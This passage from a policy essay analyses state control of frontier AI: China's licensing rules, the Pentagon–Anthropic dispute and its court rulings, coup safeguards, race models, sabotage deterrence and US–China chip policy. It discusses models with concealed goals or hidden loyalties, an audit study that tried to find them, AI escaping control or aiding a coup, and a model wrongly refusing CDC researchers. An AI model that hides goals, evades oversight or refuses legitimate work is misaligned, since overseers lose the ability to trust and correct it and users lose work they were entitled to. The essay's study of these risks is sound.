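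The comparison with oil supports a narrower fear than a coup, because the evidence is mostly about dictatorships that lasted longer than they otherwise would have. Norway nationalised much of its oil wealth and remained a democracy. The sums involved in AI are also small so far. The annual dividend from Senator Sanders's proposed fund would equal about 7 per cent of federal revenue, and it would go to the public.

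Taxes on people's incomes and wages provide more than four fifths of federal revenue today, and paying for the state gives voters bargaining power over it. That could change if AI replaced most human work. If wages shrank, the government would depend on a few AI companies for its money, whether it owned them or taxed them. Voters would lose that bargaining power, even though they could still vote.

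### An experiment on power and selfish choices

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and Antonakis, examines how power affects the person who holds it. Participants played games for real money, and some became leaders who decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could choose a payment that helped the whole group, or one that raised the leader's own earnings but reduced the group's total.

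The researchers varied leaders' power by changing how many followers and how many options they had. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who scored as more honest made less selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Powerful leaders with high testosterone behaved most selfishly.

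Because the researchers assigned power themselves, they can attribute the difference to it, which is hard to do with real politicians. But these leaders divided small sums among strangers for a short time. They faced no election, newspaper or court, and nobody had chosen them for the job. State decisions also pass through many people, some of whom can object. The experiment gives a reason not to rely on the good character of whoever runs an AI project, but it cannot be used to predict how a government with working checks would behave.

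### China's approval rules

China already requires approval for generative AI services, and its rules show that a government can attach political conditions to a licence as well as safety requirements. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination, protect personal information, improve accuracy and uphold "core socialist values". A service must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people.

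A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks, eight of which come under core socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover other problems, including those involving trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in medicine. The developer should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

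The standard is also designed to prevent a model from avoiding trouble by refusing to discuss politics at all. It requires two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Officials therefore influence both what a model tells people about politics and what it leaves out.

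China's rules for licensing chatbots suggest that a government can add political conditions to a licence with little extra work. The same assessment checks for racial bias and for subversion, so a developer that wants to sell a safe medical assistant has to satisfy both requirements. The rules are much weaker evidence that control over AI makes a government more authoritarian, since the Communist Party censored the press and the internet long before it licensed chatbots.

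The Chinese measures apply only once a model is offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or research institute could use a very capable model internally without this approval. Amodei's proposed law would apply earlier, to training and internal use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Elected governments can also put heavy pressure on AI developers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

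That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. These two uses would let a government replace soldiers and officials, so a supplier that refuses them is a small check on the government.

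Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

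Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and banned every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws.

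The Pentagon explained the designation in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government later stopped pressing the argument. Michael also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

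The government had a serious argument about who should decide how to fight. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues that officials who answer to the President and the public should make such decisions. A supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Any commander would have reason to object if, as Michael said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

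But this is an argument for choosing another supplier, which the Pentagon was free to do. Amodei had offered to help it switch, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement at about the time Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down. The military did not need to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or a company that sells boots to the army from using it for payroll.

### Two courts and two laws

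Anthropic sued in two courts because it had to challenge the two laws separately. Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a conflict. Each court's final ruling matched its earlier one.

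| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
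| Result | The court blocked the designation and the wider bans | The designation stands |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing, and misapplied the law. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed with Lin on the constitutional claims. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. They accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but called the error harmless.

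Lin has the stronger argument about motive. The refusal clearly started the dispute, but Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for treating the company as a greater risk. It is hard to see how a company's public statements could make its software more dangerous. The Pentagon could have had a real operational concern and also wanted to punish a critic.

The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law will probably matter more than its view of motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority held that a model could be a supply-chain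 risk whatever its developer intended. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice.

Congress passed the older law over fears that a globalised technology industry exposed the Pentagon to attack, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* observes that officials may now be able to use the 2018 law, traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers, against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government. The court has approved a fairly clear case of a security power spreading beyond its original purpose.

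Government control could also weaken one of the main protections against an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Such a model would occasionally refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the Pentagon could cite those refusals as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts but cannot enforce the much wider ban that Hegseth announced.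 Anthropic needed six months to win its final ruling in California. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might not have survived that long, and would have had a strong reason to sign.

### Companies can concentrate power too

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. He had a point, even though he used it to justify an unlawful order. Voters did not choose Amodei, and another chief executive could drop Anthropic's two bans next year. A company could become very dangerous if it controlled the best AI and no government was strong enough to restrain it. Davidson and colleagues treat company leaders as possible coup plotters, and these leaders are best placed to give a model a hidden loyalty.

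*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, classifies concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning one that can emerge as society adopts AI, even if no single actor intends it. For example, a few companies might come to run so much of the economy that governments could not risk offending them.

A company would have to acquire weapons, or win over people who have them, before it could rule by force. A government already has an army, police and prisons, and AI would reduce its need for the human cooperation that limits how it can use them. But democratic governments face elections and must obey courts, while a company's owners answer mainly to the law and the market. Both weak and unlimited government control of companies are therefore risky, and the worst arrangement is probably a close partnership in which neither side has a reason to expose the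 other.

### Which safeguards answer which danger

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems with several independent groups. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. None of these safeguards would work against every danger.

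| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects and suppliers | Exclusive use of the best systems | One official may command all the systems |
| Independent audit | Hidden loyalties | A model that openly obeys one leader |
| Access for courts and legislatures | Secrecy and the spread of powers | Delay, and judges' deference on security |
| Published rules of use | Replacing soldiers and officials without limits | Leaders who change or ignore the rules |

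Having several suppliers makes a coup harder only if no single supplier's systems are enough to carry it out. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly compromising each of three suppliers. If he needs all three, he succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. If he needs only one, he succeeds about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if there were a single supplier. Forethought's earlier argument against merging the laboratories is strongest when a plotter needs every supplier. The Pentagon dispute also shows a disadvantage of having many suppliers, since a government can replace one that refuses its demands with one that accepts them.

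Auditors need deep access to a model to check it for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The goal was fairly simple and the teams knew they were looking for something, so a skilled insider could probably hide a loyalty better. Still, the result is a good reason to give auditors who are independent of the project and the officials who run it more access than an ordinary customer has.

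Courts can do more when a government keeps secrets or stretches its powers. Anthropic received some of the documents behind its designation only after it sued, and those documents helped it win in California. But a judge can review a decision only after someone with a right to sue learns about it, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon where the law was ambiguous. Courts could also do little to stop a coup that took days.

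Congress can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. According to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That is well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto, but committees can hold hearings without the President's agreement. Wiblin wants them to question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests and models now in training. They could ask officials in closed session how agencies use those models. He also thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports might attract enough votes to override a veto.

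Published rules are the only safeguard in the table that directly addresses a leader's need for soldiers and officials. They could require human approval before a system uses lethal force, forbid partisan use of government AI, and bar any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" adds no limits beyond those in law, and American law does not yet contain most of these rules. Congress could put them in the annual defence bill, which Wiblin says presidents find hard to veto.

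## How rivals respond, and how the leading state treats them

Government control of frontier AI also changes how foreign governments see the technology. Beijing sees a powerful American model mostly as a commercial challenge when a company sells it to banks and software firms. The model looks more like a weapon once Washington guards it, decides who may use it and gives it to American intelligence agencies first.

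### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state does something to protect itself, and a rival that cannot be sure of its intentions arms in response. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy break into them, and a foreign government cannot tell which use the owner intends.

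The measures that best protect a model also make it look more threatening to rivals. The guarded project that Harris and Harris propose would have secret research, vetted staff and a chain of command modeled on the one for nuclear weapons. Its main purpose might be to keep out thieves and prevent accidents, but to Chinese officials it would look much like a weapons project. They would be partly right, since Aschenbrenner wants such a project in part for the military advantage.

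According to the Cairo Review commentary *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the state's. American analysts often assume that China's laboratories are effectively nationalised. The commentary finds no evidence that those laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry, but a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that one of them, DeepSeek, was helping the Chinese military. Each government has to guess how far the other's companies serve the state, and cautious officials will tend to assume that they work closely with it.

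### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such hostility could make AI less safe. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

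A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then win, and because its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ, that is also roughly what winning is worth to it. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower has no reason to overtake if

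s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or, rearranged, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, its safety is 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3. The chance of disaster, 1 − s, therefore rises from 50 to 70 per cent even though nobody's technology has changed.

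The paper also averages the risk over many possible races. If the teams are completely hostile and each one's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, teams that know each other's capabilities cause a disaster two times in three when there are two of them, and five times in six when there are five. Surprisingly, the two-team risk falls to one in two if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has less reason to rush.

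These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI settles everything, that all teams are equally hostile, and that each gain in safety slows a team by the same amount. It also assumes that teams cannot negotiate, steal from each other or attack each other. But it shows why control can help and harm at once. If a secret government project increased America's lead from 0.3 to 0.4 by stopping theft, but frightened China enough to raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.44. If enmity rose only to 0.7, safety would improve. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, so the model cannot show whether a particular policy is wise.

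### Whether rivals would race, steal or attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider more ways rivals could respond. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions that usually justify an American race to superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

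If superintelligence could stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They could try to keep up by stealing the project's research and model weights. Security good enough to prevent this would increase the risk that they attack the project before it finishes.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no reason to race them. America might hide its progress, although a huge project would leave traces in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and America would not have the large lead that is supposed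 to give it time for safety work.

This argument is hard to reject if one shares Aschenbrenner's view of the technology, but much weaker if one expects AI to improve gradually and spread through the economy. In that case, a state that is a year behind can catch up or buy what it needs, and has little reason to risk a war. Leaders may also disagree about which view is right. If American officials think they are building a decisive weapon and Chinese officials think they are watching a commercial boom, China might not react until late, and might then react in alarm.

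There is some evidence of theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The accusation comes from a rival government, but it is consistent with Anthropic's complaints about distillation.

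### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, accept that rivals might attack an AI project but think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War arrangement in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it.

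Under MAIM, a state that raced to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do so whether or not they thought the state could control its AI, since an AI that escaped control could harm them as much as one that obeyed Washington. They might begin with spying and quiet interference in training runs, then move on to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter both superpowers from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already roughly in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to damage. Their view has some support from former special forces operators, who claim that $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre.

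To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see some of what happens in their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Harris and Harris also want remote sites, but to protect the project. A remote site is easier to guard, but a rival's threat to bomb it is also more believable, because the rival could more easily do so without killing thousands of civilians.

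Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with MAD in their 2025 commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, and it can do so from submarines that survived. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state has to act before the dangerous AI exists. It must decide that a particular training run is the one that will produce that AI, although the run may look just like the one before it.

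A saboteur also cannot be sure of success. An explosion could destroy a cluster while a copy of the weights survived elsewhere, and a state that expected an attack could bury its data centres or spread them out. A rival that saw this happening would have a reason to strike while it still could. Mutual assured destruction is stable largely because neither side loses its ability to retaliate by waiting.

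The threat may not be believable either. Suppose Chinese leaders thought that an American project had a 5 per cent chance of giving America permanent dominance, and that a missile strike on it had a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If they thought the two outcomes equally bad, they would not order the strike. They might still try a cyberattack, which is easier to deny, but one that delayed the project by a month would be a weak deterrent.

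A frightened state might therefore plausibly resort to sabotage, but sabotage is doubtful as a stable way to prevent a race. There is little direct historical evidence, because nobody has yet come close to the kind of monopoly that would provoke it. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

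### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman think the race is avoidable. They believe people who call it inevitable have mistaken a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other holds back, and races only because it fears the other will.

They illustrate this with invented scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone scores only 2 because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy to whoever controls the system.

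Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the scores. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half. If it were worth 12, the state would always do better by racing, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

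The main question is therefore whether leaders think they could win safely. Those who believe that a superintelligence would probably obey its owner, and that the owner would use it well, will put a high value on winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. America races because the first risk is lower. If a way of checking on China brought the second figure below 10 per cent, restraint would become the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

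States often reject inspections because inspectors can learn other military secrets while checking for cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because building it would take the largest data centres, and a state could keep its military systems elsewhere.

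This seems too optimistic today, when the largest data centres also train commercial models and serve paying customers. A company could honestly say that its next training run was meant to build a better coding assistant and still produce something that alarmed its rivals. Like Belfield, Katzke and Futerman concede that smaller or more scattered training runs would be harder to check.

Armstrong and colleagues modeled an AI race without treaties and found that knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk, whereas Katzke and Futerman want rivals to see more. The two positions are compatible. Knowing that a competitor is close behind gives a racing team a reason to cut corners, but the same knowledge can reassure two states that have agreed to stop. Openness could therefore do harm if it comes before any agreement.

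### What America did with a nuclear monopoly

Rivals also need to predict how the leading state would treat them once it was far ahead. The best-known precedent is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during those four years, although some prominent people wanted it to. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The United States also got little of what it wanted from the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing. That June, Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain of the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these aircraft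 could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

This record is mildly reassuring, but America's restraint was partly due to weakness. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. It had also sent most of its army home, and Soviet troops could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. A superintelligence that could disable an enemy's weapons without killing many people would remove several of these reasons for restraint.

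Leading states also tend to think their monopolies are safer than they are. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in 1953, four years later than it did. The Baruch Plan did nothing to stop Stalin's crash programme, which benefited from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The United States came closer to attacking a weaker rival in the early 1960s, when officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In 1963 American diplomats sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States again decided against force, but it had considered it for much the same reason that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to consider bombing a data centre.

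### Whether nuclear superiority wins disputes

The leading state could also use its advantage to make demands. Two 2013 studies in the journal *International Organization* tested whether nuclear weapons help states do this and appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* studied compellence, which means forcing another state to change what it is doing, rather than deterring it from doing something new. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined whether the side with more nuclear weapons got its way in crises between nuclear-armed states.

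| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 200 threats to use force unless another state gave way, 1918 to 2001 | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states, 1945 to 2001 |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | The side with more nuclear weapons and the side with fewer |
| Result | Nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed | The superior side won about 54 per cent of the time, the inferior side about 15 per cent |
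| Explanation | Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things and very costly to use | A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run more risk |

Both findings could be true, because the studies address different questions. A nuclear state might gain little from threatening a country that has no bomb, since few people would believe it would use a bomb over a border dispute, but still have an advantage over another nuclear state when the two are moving towards war. Kroenig also counts cases in which a state successfully defended what it already had, which is easier than forcing another state to give something up.

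Kroenig has fewer than 52 independent observations, because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and several pairs come from the same crisis. The United States often had the larger nuclear arsenal, and its wealth, allies and conventional forces may have won disputes that he credits to warheads. Sechser and Fuhrmann have a larger sample, but states choose when to make threats, which could bias their results. A nuclear state might get its way quietly on easy issues and make open threats only in hard cases, which would make its weapons look less useful than they are. They tested for this and found the same result, though such tests depend on assumptions about the threats that states chose not to make.

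Sechser and Fuhrmann's study bears more directly on the American monopoly than Kroenig's, which covers only crises between nuclear states. It suggests that a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not make other states obey. They argue that nuclear threats fail because the weapon destroys what its owner wants and using it has serious consequences for the owner. Those reasons may not apply to AI. A state with much better AI might be able to shut down a rival's ports for a day, restart them, and repeat this until the rival gave in. It could carry out such a threat at little risk to itself, and rivals would find the threat easy to believe. A large AI lead could therefore be a better tool of coercion than the atomic bomb was, and rivals have reason to worry about it even if they accept that America behaved fairly well after 1945.

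### How China has responded

Since American chip controls began in October 2022, China has responded most clearly by making and buying its own chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that foreign suppliers such as Nvidia will have 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025. Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon would have nearly all the rest. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks this progress has made Beijing more comfortable with the controls already in place.

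American rules keep Nvidia's best products out of China, so Huawei would have gained customers even if its chips had not improved, and its market share does not show how good they are. It is more telling that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because they were trying to build a complete set of chips of their own, and that they were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but both claims can be true, since China may be accepting worse chips now so that Washington has less power over it later.

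Chip controls probably increase the United States' lead in the short run, which in the race model makes the leader safer. But they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that American rules cannot restrict, and each Chinese factory that replaces an American supplier reduces what Washington could offer or withhold in a future negotiation.

Beijing has also kept closer control of its laboratories without taking them over, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Besides applying the approval rules for chatbots, officials can allocate computing power, direct state-owned companies to become partners or customers, and give firms administrative guidance. These tools make formal ownership less necessary. A takeover could also drive away the young engineers the laboratories depend on, as critics fear it would in America.

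This control extends to researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Harris and Harris propose that Americans account for their foreign travel, for much the same reason.

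Beijing might impose harsher measures if it thought American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. The Cairo Review lists this among the conditions that could lead to such measures, which would probably start with compulsory government access and tighter licensing. An American national project might therefore help create a Chinese one, which supporters of the American project cite as the reason to start it.

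Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, including the Pentagon. This openness does not fit the picture of a secret arms race. It is a sensible strategy for a developer that is somewhat behind, because it gives away little that the leaders lack, attracts users around the world, and avoids having to serve them all from scarce chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with this technology. American controls make the offer more attractive, because Washington cannot switch off a downloaded model. But a Chinese laboratory that took the lead would have less reason to keep publishing, and Beijing could tell it to stop.

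In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying from 4 to 14 months. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to do well on well-known tests, so the real gap may be larger, and American companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Still, China is months behind in models but years behind in chips, which suggests that chip controls have slowed it less than their supporters hoped. Efficient methods, rented foreign chips and distillation could each partly explain why the gap in models is smaller.

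These responses look more like racing than sabotage or restraint, but the race is mostly commercial. China's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through the country's industry, public services and science. Little public evidence suggests that Beijing has organised a crash programme for superintelligence like the one Aschenbrenner fears. If Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence to be decisive, they are less likely to bomb a data centre, but they also have less reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

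### The November chip rule

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on chips for foreign data centres applies once Chinese companies can rent the equivalent of more than about 750 Nvidia H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than a century to reach 10²⁷, roughly the size of today's largest training runs. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but would prevent a frontier training run.

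The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or work, so a company that rents 700 chips in each of 50 places may still be covered. The rule also applies to chips after delivery, so a data centre in Malaysia that starts renting to a Chinese company may need permission for machines it installed earlier. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

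Officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban. Enforcement will be the hard part, because a shell company can hide its owner and the American government has to rely on foreign landlords to find out who is really renting.

China objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accusing Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted.

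China could do real damage by restricting exports. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension would expire in late November. Manufacturers need these metals for some chips, optical equipment and weapons. China could also restore its controls on rare earths, though the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero warned that this would destroy the trade truce, which is due for renewal by 10 January. Each country controls something the other needs, and this has so far restrained both.

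### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two presidents met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability" and planned a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that this left out advanced chips, AI and export controls. According to a more hopeful analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting brought AI into a more practical kind of strategic dialogue.

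American and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI by the time Xi Jinping came to Washington in September. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold another by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials without such a channel would have to guess whether it was an accident or an act of war.

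Neither step required either country to slow down. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said American negotiators had excluded national security export controls from negotiation. That makes a larger bargain difficult, because access to chips is one of the few things Washington could trade for Chinese restraint. Beijing also has little reason to discuss restraint if it suspects that safety rules are another way of keeping it behind.

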